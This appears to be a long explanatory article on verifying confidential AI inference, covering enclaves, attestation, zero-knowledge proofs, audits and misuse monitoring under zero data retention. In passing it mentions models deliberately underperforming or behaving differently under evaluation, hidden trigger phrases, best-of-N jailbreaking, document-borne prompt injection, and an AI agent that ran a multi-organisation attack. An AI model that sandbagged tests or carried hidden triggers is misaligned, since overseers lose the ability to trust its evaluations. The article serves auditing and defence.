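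Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, shows why. It uses many of the same parts as Apple's service, including third-party relays, anonymous credentials and servers without administrative access. But in the version that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, Google's own systems determined whether a server was running approved software. The phone held a fixed public key, and a Google service called Keystore held the matching private key. Borg Prime, the system that controls all the jobs on Google's network, checked a server's attestation and then issued it a token. Keystore used the private key for a server only if the server presented that token.

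A single administrator would find this hard to defeat, because different teams manage Borg Prime, Keystore and the AI chips under separate procedures. Google as a whole could defeat it by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google had firmly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They regard that exception as unavoidable, since Google makes the chips that read the data and could build a leak into them.

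Apple's users depend on Apple in much the same way. It writes the phone's checking software, signs the server software and, in its own data centres, designs the chip that produces the attestation. But Apple's arrangement makes an altered server more likely to be detected, because approving one would leave a public record that outsiders could examine.

Google published less at first. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google puts hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. Outsiders couldn't read the programs, so they couldn't judge whether a change was harmless. Google put off letting outside experts inspect the attestations until future releases.

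Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes a September 2026 update that includes a public record of the software, another independent audit, and devices that verify the software before they send data. The planned memory makes verification more important. If a service deletes everything after each reply, there is little for a thief to take, but a memory that works across devices requires stored data, and users will need to know who can decrypt it. Apple has a milder version of this problem, since its security guide now describes an agent that carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next.

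The 2025 audit of Google's service took ten consultants 100 person-days, including 15 to write and review the public summary. They found that under particular conditions an attacker might use timing to identify a user despite the relay, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users creates enough noise to prevent it. The consultants also found ways to overload parts of the service and a weakness in the protocol that encrypts the connection, which they rated as low risk. They did not examine the AMD-based confidential-computing platform underneath, or the phone apps that use the service. The audit is therefore good evidence about the parts Google built on top of that platform, but it doesn't show whether the platform itself is secure.

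Meta's Private Processing offers AI features such as message summaries in WhatsApp, whose messages Meta otherwise can't read. It follows Apple's general design, using anonymous credentials, sending requests through an outside relay, and checking the enclave's software against a log kept by a third party. But it runs on processors and AI chips that Meta buys from other companies.

Microsoft's confidential inference on Azure encrypts each request with a public key for the whole service rather than for particular machines. A key-management service, which runs in an enclave, gives the private key only to machines whose attestation satisfies a stated policy. This makes it easier to add machines, but every approved machine can open every request encrypted with that key. Apple limits each request to a few servers. Business customers may care more about whether the policy also covers the model and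 its instructions, as it does in the Azure grant-evaluation service.

In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design meant to protect both the model's weights and users' prompts. If an AI chip has no confidential mode of its own, a small trusted program controls what it runs. An outsider checking such a system would need to examine that program closely, since the chip's protection depends on it.

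Makers say that enclaves now slow computation only a little. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google, which sells the system, claims a "near-zero" performance penalty for the TPU 8tx, an AI system that extends AMD's memory protection to Google's own accelerators. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. Google and AMD call the TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. For Private AI Compute, Google had relied on what it called a "hardened" TPU platform with properties comparable to an enclave's. Much of the remaining burden is engineering, because the provider has to do without ordinary debugging tools, publish its software and pay people to attack it.

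### Approved software can still do harm

An attestation identifies the software a provider is running, but people can easily mistake it for proof that the software keeps their data private. A provider could publish a program that stores every prompt, run exactly that program and produce a valid attestation. The customer would be protected only if someone had read the program and objected.

| Provider's claim | What a valid attestation contributes | What else the customer needs |
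|---|---|---|
| "The server runs release 12" | Direct evidence | A chip whose signing key nobody has stolen |
| "Release 12 deletes your prompt" | Nothing by itself | A competent outsider who has examined release 12 |
| "The model we had audited wrote this answer" | Direct evidence, if the measurement covers the weights, instructions and settings | The same measurement in the audit report |
| "The model gives sound advice" | Nothing | Tests of the model's behaviour |
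| "Nobody has tapped the machine" | Very little | Physical inspection |

Settings deserve more attention than they usually get, because the same program can behave quite differently with another configuration. Apple's security guide has a chapter on properties that can change while a server is running. An auditor who approved the bank's agent would want to know, for example, whether somebody could later raise its payment limit without changing the measurement.

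Agents also send information out of the enclave. If the bank's agent looks up a shop's address on an outside website to investigate a disputed charge, that website receives some information about the customer, and the attestation doesn't cover what the website does with it. For some lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch a record from a server without revealing which record the user wanted. Ordinary websites don't offer this, and an agent that makes a payment must disclose it to the recipient's bank anyway.

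A model running inside an enclave can make the same mistakes as one running outside it. It may give a customer bad advice about her debts, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document she uploaded, even though the attestation is valid. Privacy makes these faults harder to find because the provider's staff can no longer read the conversations.

### Who can touch the machine?

Everything described so far depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers showed that they could forge attestations. A user's device cannot distinguish a forged attestation from a genuine one.

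An attacker with a stolen key could do more damage than one who taps a single server, because they could sign false measurements for other machines, even ones with no enclave, until the chipmaker or the provider revoked the key. The user's phone would check the signature, find the expected measurement and encrypt the request so that the attacker could read it.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access. That is consistent with how they define the protection, and such an attack takes skill, equipment and time alone with a server. Enclaves remain useful against remote hackers and against administrators who can't physically reach the server. But the companies' answer doesn't much help a customer whose main worry is the host, because the host can open the server whenever it likes.

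Cloud companies rely on guards, locks and procedures to make up for the limits of enclaves. Google's 2025 description of Private AI Compute lists the physical security of its data centres among the protections. Such security may well keep out intruders, but users must still trust the host to control its own staff and buildings, and enclaves were supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

Apple accepts that a sufficiently skilled attacker who gets hold of a server might extract data from it. It tries to make the theft expensive to repeat and to prevent the attacker from targeting a chosen user. Its hardware ledger also helps against stolen keys, provided that devices or the service reject keys from machines that aren't listed in it. A stolen key from a listed machine would still be accepted unless the requirement for a second vendor's attestation blocked it.

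Who owns the building that houses the servers therefore matters to the bank. If the provider also hosts the agent, it physically controls the machines that process the requests it has promised not to read. The bank could house the servers itself, but then the provider would have to worry about its model weights, which would be on the bank's premises and protected by the same chips. A separate host with nothing to gain from the requests or the weights would suit both better. The bank and the provider could seal the servers, record every visit and let the auditor inspect the seals without notice, although the host might still collude with one of them or receive a government order that it may not disclose.

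## How can a model be checked while its weights stay secret?

The bank's provider won't show its model's weights to the bank, its customers or the auditor. Outsiders still want to check that the model has a stated property, such as a score on a safety test or equal treatment of two groups of customers, and that this same model is answering the requests. Neither claim is much use without the other, because a provider could test one model and serve another.

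A busy provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), skipping layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or reusing a cached answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists these methods as realistic and notes that statistical tests on the answers fail when the provider replaces 20% of them or fewer. Others may cheat too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that swap in a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

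### Proving a calculation without showing the weights

For a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. It then rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the claim as:

```
C(x, w) = y
```

Here C is the circuit, x is the customer's prompt, y is the answer and w is the secret weights. The provider has to show that it knows a w that makes the equation true and matches the published commitment.

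A toy model might score loan applications with two weights. It multiplies the applicant's income by one weight and her debts by the other, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The multiplications and the addition fit directly into the circuit, but the replacement step doesn't, so the provider uses a lookup. A public table lists every allowed pair of input and output, and the provider proves that its own pair is in the table. A language model needs the same kinds of operations, repeated billions of times.

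The checker doesn't have to repeat all this. The provider encodes its intermediate results as polynomials and commits to them. Two of these polynomials are equal everywhere if every step is correct, and differ otherwise. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so testing them at one random point is enough. *Sable*, a proof system by Solberg (2026), draws the random points from sets of at least 2^124 numbers. If the polynomials had degree one million, a false calculation would have less than a one in 10^31 chance of passing.

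The provider computes the test point by hashing its own commitments, so nobody else has to be online to choose it, and the provider can't know the point until it has fixed its numbers. The provider also mixes random masks into the polynomials, so that the few values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights. Anyone can check the resulting file later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

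Sable leaves out the masks. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

The circuit's arithmetic works like a clock, where numbers that pass the top restart from zero. On a clock with seven positions, 5 + 4 gives 2, so a cheat could pass off 2 as the true sum. Sable's clock has about 2.1 billion positions, and some sums inside a language model reach half that number. Solberg therefore limits the numbers in each step to guarantee that none of them passes the top.

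The circuit also handles only whole numbers, while AI services normally compute with decimals that the chip rounds at every step. The provider therefore has to convert its model to whole numbers and base the proof on the converted version, which may give different answers from the original.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Until recently, proofs were far too slow for large models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a system that can prove an answer came from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. An older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU for a model with 13 billion weights.

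On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves replies from Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Maverick's design helps because only about 17 billion of its parameters are active for any one token. FlashProve requires this type of model, known as a mixture of experts.

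FlashProve's headline speed counts every token the model reads, including the customer's prompt, but its default proof confirms only the next token. The speed also depends on proving 24 requests together. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt, presumably for a request proved alone. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, apparently with no loss of speed, but it accepts tokens that the model did not rank highest.

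| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
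| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Part of the reply covered by default | One token | Every token, random choices and where the reply stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, while Solberg compared Sable with his own software for running the whole-number model.

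If each of the bank's 1,000,000 monthly requests fit into 1,024 tokens, four H100s could prove them all in about a month, and the proofs would take up about 19 TB. A bank could afford that, but an agent that reads account histories and letters about disputed charges will often need far more than 1,024 tokens per request. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, Sable would cost $64,000 a month and would not keep the weights secret.

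The whole-number versions create a bigger obstacle. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary decimal arithmetic with FlashProve's whole-number model. None of the replies matched that model's first choice of token at every position. To offer strict FlashProve proofs, an honest provider therefore has to replace its present service with the whole-number model, and customers may notice the difference. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests, so much of the disagreement is probably harmless.

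FlashProve's proof hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and Infobae notes that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Ticong found no announced plan to use FlashProve in Anthropic's commercial services.

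Checking takes much less computation when the weights are public. Merbaum and colleagues let a server do a model's large matrix multiplications, while the customer's computer does the rest and tests the server's results. To test whether A × B = C, a computer can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Maverick speeds this up by preparing encoded copies of the weight matrices in advance. A laptop and a desktop got between 7 and 33 tokens a second from Llama 4 this way, with almost no extra work for the server. But the preparation requires the weights, so the bank's provider can't offer this check while keeping its weights secret.

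### Proving a test score

The same technique can prove a property of a secret model. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model on every test question, compares the answers with the correct ones and adds up the score, all inside the circuit. It then reveals only the total score and the proof. South uses zkSNARKs this way to prove claims about performance and fairness.

To check fairness, the auditor might test whether the bank's agent grants refunds equally often to customers under and over 65. The circuit would compute the refund rate for each group and reveal only the difference. The proof would be exact for the ages on record, but it would still verify if the bank had entered those ages wrongly.

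At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, proving the answers to 500 test questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take roughly 78 minutes at most on one H100. A provider could afford to do this for every new release, even if proving every customer's answer were too expensive.

Scaramuzza and colleagues want to make such proofs a routine part of auditing. Their framework, ZKMLOps, starts with a document that specifies the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life cycle, the item to examine and the proof system to use. The stages run from data preparation, through training and testing, to individual answers and monitoring in service. Engineers choose a proof system based on five properties, including proof size and resistance to future quantum computers. The software then gathers the committed material, runs the chosen system and tracks the audit's progress.

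The ZKMLOps paper tests its framework with two proof systems on small models for tabular data and on versions of MobileNet-v2, an image classifier. The framework's own overhead stayed stable and mattered less as the proofs grew. This shows that the surrounding software works, but a proof for a language model would still take as long as the proof system requires.

Their most useful recommendation is to use a full proof for audits on demand, in which an auditor asks about particular decisions after the fact. The bank's supervisor might select 20 rejected disputes and ask for proof that the approved model handled each one. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat the proofs as evidence for an auditor to assess and don't claim that a proof settles whether a company complied with the law. The supervisor would still have to decide whether rejecting those disputes was lawful.

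### A secret exam on a secret model

In all these proofs, the provider runs the model, so it sees the questions. A testing organisation that wants to keep its questions secret needs a different method. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts both the provider's weights and the tester's questions into an enclave.

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. An enclave starts up and produces an attestation with its public key. The provider and the auditor each check the attestation, then the provider sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the system. It releases one overall score, signs a statement linking that score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes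 the statement in a transparency log.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. *Model verifiability* and *audit verifiability* mean the signed statement identifies the exact model and the exact test. *Confidentiality* means the weights and the questions stay secret. *Transparency* requires the enclave's software and the hashes to be public, so anyone can rebuild the test environment. The other two goals apply to the service customers use afterwards. *Statelessness* means each customer's session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory. *Output verifiability* means each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and its test score.

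The last goal is to show that the model serving customers is the one that was tested. Before answering anyone, the enclave hashes the model it has received and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the published test result. A customer who gets a harmful reply can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves had little memory and no access to AI chips, so Schnabl and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits and used ordinary processors. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

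| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In their introduction, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of running a model in the enclave at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of an AI chip. But the 21.7 figure compares a processor outside the enclave with the chip. Running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on the chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test of 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours.

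Newer hardware should do much better. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with AI chips that support enclaves, and Song cites measurements of a 2.9% to 15.4% loss of speed on an H100. An enclave is likely to add far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, and it can run the model in ordinary decimal arithmetic, but everyone has to trust the hardware maker. Running the test on several makers' enclaves would let each party choose which result to believe, but a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights and the questions. Schnabl and colleagues also say their design resists attackers with physical access, which looks optimistic after researchers forged attestations in October 2025.

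The design lets an enclave certify that a small model is a rounded copy of a larger one, so that the provider can test the copy and serve the original. The certificate shows where the copy came from, but the two models may still behave differently. In the prototype, the rounded model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the full-precision model on the AI chip. Other differences in settings may explain part of this gap, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the safety results of one version apply to the other.

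### Recomputing part of the work

A provider can let someone recheck small pieces of the work afterwards, which avoids the heavy computation of full proofs and the need to fit a whole model into an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called AFTUNE.

Suppose a model has 64 layers, which AFTUNE divides into eight blocks of eight. The provider answers a request on its usual chips, saves the numbers that pass from each block to the next, and gives the customer their hashes. Later, the customer picks the fifth block to check. An enclave on the provider's side loads the saved input and the weights for layers 33 to 40, checks them against their hashes, recomputes the block and compares the result with the saved output. The customer learns whether the block passed without seeing the weights. Because each block's output is the next block's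 input, if the provider swaps in false numbers at one point, at least one block's saved output will not follow from its saved input.

AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning, in which a provider adjusts a model with a customer's data. If the bank ordered 1,000 training steps on its dispute records, the provider could run only 600 and charge for all 1,000. AFTUNE divides the work by layers and training steps, so an enclave can recheck a few layers over a few steps.

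The recomputed numbers rarely match the saved ones exactly, because chips round as they add and the order of the additions can change the result. A chip that keeps three significant digits will calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers, and the order can change with the software or with how many other requests the chip is handling. EigenAI keeps the conditions the same so that every run matches. AFTUNE allows the results to differ slightly.

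A provider can cheat while staying within the rounding error that a check tolerates. Song measured one way to do this, in which the provider ignores the parts of a long text that barely affect the next token. This could save up to 12–15% of the computation with 4,000 tokens of text, and up to 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one extra number in each attention calculation, the step that weighs the earlier text, cut the latter range to 19–37%.

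FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and needs no enclave. The provider runs its model as usual in floating-point arithmetic and commits to the intermediate results. It then proves only a random selection of steps. Each proof starts from the inputs the chip actually used, so rounding errors don't build up from one step to the next and the tolerance for error can stay small.

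The default settings are meant to catch a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong. Each random sample then has at least a 50% chance of landing on a bad step, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 2^-105. The system needs this many samples because the provider derives the random selection from its own commitments. It could change something trivial and try again until the selection contained only good steps. Even after 2^64 attempts, its chance of success would be about 2^-41. If an outsider supplies the randomness after the provider has committed, 51 samples are enough for Song's more modest target.

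The guarantee doesn't cover cheating below the threshold, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that common cheats affect more of the computation, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong. A customer can ask for a threshold of 10%, but the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

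Song's measurements cover much smaller models than FlashProve's. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took 450 seconds to generate on an AI chip, was about 8 MB and took 11 seconds to check. The whole process took roughly 103 times as long as producing the reply. Part of the argument that the newest version hides the weights is unfinished. Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them.

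### How many replies to check

Whether 1% is enough depends on how often the provider cheats. If it substitutes a share p of its answers, one random check misses with probability 1 − p. If an auditor checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose the provider sends 1% of the bank's requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who checks 300 answers has about a 95% chance of catching the substitution. If the provider substitutes only 0.1%, the auditor's chance falls to about 26%, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 checks. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of requests substituted. The total number of requests hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. At FlashProve's speed, 300 short requests would take about 45 minutes to prove, and 3,000 would take about eight hours.

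The formula assumes that the selection is random and that the provider can't predict it. If the auditor always tests from the same account, the provider can serve that account honestly while cheating others. A random sample across the whole service can also miss a provider that cheats one small customer. If a shop makes 200 of a million requests and gets the cheaper model every time, 3,000 random checks have only about a 45% chance of detecting the swap. The shop could detect it by checking just one of its own requests.

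The check also has to be reliable. If it misses half of the substitutions because they fall within the tolerance, the chance of catching a provider that substitutes 1% of answers with 300 checks drops from 95% to about 78%. A check that wrongly rejects one honest answer in 1,000 will also raise about three false alarms in 3,000 checks. If the provider substitutes 0.1% of answers, the auditor would expect about as many real substitutions in those checks, and would need a second test to tell them from the false alarms.

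Finally, the provider has to commit to its answers and the records behind them before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, once it learns which requests the auditor picked, it can run the promised model on only those and hand over the results. AFTUNE and FlashProve-Next both have the provider commit first for this reason.

### What the test left out

Even a perfect proof of a test score covers only the questions in the test. If a model answers 490 of 500 questions safely, the proof confirms that score for those 500 questions. Another model could give the same 500 answers, with an equally valid proof, and behave quite differently on every other prompt. More computing power can't fix this, because the claim being proved is only about the 500 test questions.

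Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently under test conditions. A developer could train a model to do the same, and Schnabl and colleagues warn that models may deliberately underperform in evaluations. Proving that the tested model is the one in service wouldn't rule this out, because the same weights can produce both behaviours.

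A provider can also mislead by running 20 tests and proving only its best score, even if that score is accurate. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the test in advance and requiring the provider to publish the result whatever it is. The size of the model may also be misleading. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills much of a large model with zeros or other trivial weights. The proof still confirms that the committed weights produced the answer, although most of them contributed nothing useful.

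Testing the model on the bank's real requests would better reflect what customers experience. If the auditor draws 3,000 of them at random and finds no unsafe answer, the rate of unsafe answers that month was probably below 0.1%. But both this sample and the original test would almost certainly miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a customer types a particular phrase.

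## How can a provider find misuse in conversations it has promised not to read?

An auditor can test a sample of the bank's real requests only if somebody has kept them, and many business customers don't allow the provider to keep them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider checks each prompt and answer for signs of misuse while it handles the request, then discards both.

This catches requests that are dangerous by themselves but misses an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login. On Monday he asks the agent which software the payments department uses, and on Tuesday he asks how a known flaw in that software works. On Thursday, from a second stolen account, he asks for a script that looks for the flaw on a list of machines. A security engineer might send any one of these requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing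 to keep zero data retention* includes a similar example from OpenAI, in which each request looks like ordinary research and only the whole series suggests an attempted cyberattack.

Attackers can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, which means sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that the model will answer one. If one variation in 1,000 works, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 39% chance of success. A filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't link all 500 to the same person.

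Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. This could be as little as a risk score for each request. But a score reflects only what the provider's software was set to detect that day. If the provider learns in July how attackers were working in June, June's scores probably won't help it find them, whereas it could search stored conversations for the method.

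### What "zero" leaves out

Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines ZDR as not storing prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disk, after sending the reply to the customer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks so that it can enforce its usage policy. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer has. It also keeps whatever the law requires, such as chats that a court orders it to preserve.

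Providers treat child sexual abuse material separately. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so the company keeps flagged images for its staff to review, even for ZDR customers. On its own services, Anthropic compares uploads with fingerprints of known images and uses software to look for new ones.

Some features require storage. Anthropic keeps batch job results for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. A ZDR customer can use these features, but the arrangement doesn't cover the data involved. A programmer at the bank could start storing customers' letters at Anthropic by adding one feature to the agent, perhaps without the compliance department noticing. Customers under Anthropic's healthcare arrangement have more protection from this mistake, because the system rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature.

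Customers also can't see whether a provider has kept its promise. Abdullahi mentions a recent case in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* involving OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers. Researchers found that some prompts were exposed or travelled through undisclosed third parties. OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints, the addresses software sends requests to, from its ZDR list.

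### June 2026: Anthropic keeps everything for 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default for its most capable models. The change applied to Mythos 5, open only to approved partners, and Fable 5, a widely available version of the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that software can detect government espionage and extortion campaigns that use stolen data only by looking across many requests. Anthropic would therefore keep every prompt and answer for 30 days.

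Later evidence supported the argument, though it came from Anthropic itself. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the company's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Those sessions would be hard to connect by checking single requests.

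Anthropic stored the conversations of its direct customers, while Amazon and Google stored those of customers on their own platforms. Automated systems scanned the text. Anthropic's staff could not read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if the software flagged it. Each time they did, the system added an entry to what Anthropic calls a tamper-proof log, and the reviewers could not suppress that entry. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive records of access. Such a log protects customers from a dishonest reviewer, but customers who don't receive access records still have to trust the company that runs it.

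Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Their rules strictly limited who could see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers weren't allowed to. To add a company that stores sensitive data, these customers also had to notify their own customers and change contracts.

Anthropic had predicted in a report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also warned that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't copy it.

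The change also meant that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, had to turn on a data-sharing setting to use Fable 5. Three days later, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models from everyone, citing a US government directive on export controls. The setting stayed on after the withdrawal, so InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had enabled sharing for a whole account to restore the old default. Fable 5 has since returned.

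The choice of 30 days also lacks a public justification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days specifically. If an attacker waited 31 days between steps, no two steps would be in storage at the same time. With a longer period, Anthropic could catch attackers who wait longer, but a thief could also take more conversations. To judge the trade-off, customers would need to know how many more attacks Anthropic's software finds with 30 days of data than with seven.

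### August: OpenAI wants the customer to keep the evidence

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the conversations stay on machines that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which OpenAI stores the conversations but the customer holds the encryption keys. In both, automated software looks for patterns across related requests.

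If the software finds suspected misuse, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to take action against the account. Its staff can't open the flagged conversation unless the customer shares it. The exception for suspected child abuse images still applies. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention (ZDR).

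In Gogia's summary of the disagreement as of August, Anthropic wanted enough of the text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that OpenAI's approach moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false alarms. OpenAI said only that customers could investigate an alert using their own records and share relevant material to appeal. But the material that would clear a customer is often what the customer wanted to keep private. For example, a hospital that triggers an alert while studying a dangerous virus might have to choose between showing OpenAI its patients' data and losing its account.

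In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems. Updates are difficult because the provider has to keep changing its scanning software as attackers change their methods. Every new version has access to the customer's text, so someone has to check that it sends out only the alert.

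OpenAI told customers to expect the first rollout and a technical white paper in September, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) also reported. Metz reported that by late November OpenAI was offering ZDR to eligible customers of its most advanced models and running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its systems process them.

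### September to November: Anthropic moves the data out

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design it, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautions that the participants were large buyers who volunteered, so their views may not represent the wider market. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR.

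A public beta opened on 23 November for eligible organisations using Anthropic's platform, Amazon's or Google's. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already evaluated the system privately.

If the bank joins, each prompt and answer goes into its own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key, and software promptly deletes the temporary copies elsewhere. The bank must keep the conversations for 30 days. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic's software would make "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. Anthropic hasn't said how many days of traffic a scan considers together, so an outsider can't work out how far apart an attacker would need to space the steps to avoid detection.

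If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged conversations, but none of their text. The bank's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and some metadata but can't open the conversations. On Anthropic's own platform, the team should respond within seven calendar days. That is a long time if an agent is already breaking into other companies' systems, although Anthropic's separate real-time checks still run on every request.

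Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the stored records can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers, and that they are in a protected format the customer's own staff can't read directly. The bank owns the storage and controls the key, but its investigators would presumably need another copy of a flagged conversation to see what happened. If the bank relied on the safety records alone, it might have a reference number for the conversation but no text its investigators could read.

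Holding the key also protects the customer less than it may seem to. The scanning software has to decrypt the conversations to search them, so the bank must let it use the key. The bank can log every use and withdraw permission later, but while the permission lasts, it relies on the operator's assurance that only software sees the text. On Bedrock and in Google's own version of the service, that operator is the cloud company. An enclave with a public list of approved scanners would let the bank check the assurance itself.

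| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their platforms | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's encryption | The customer |
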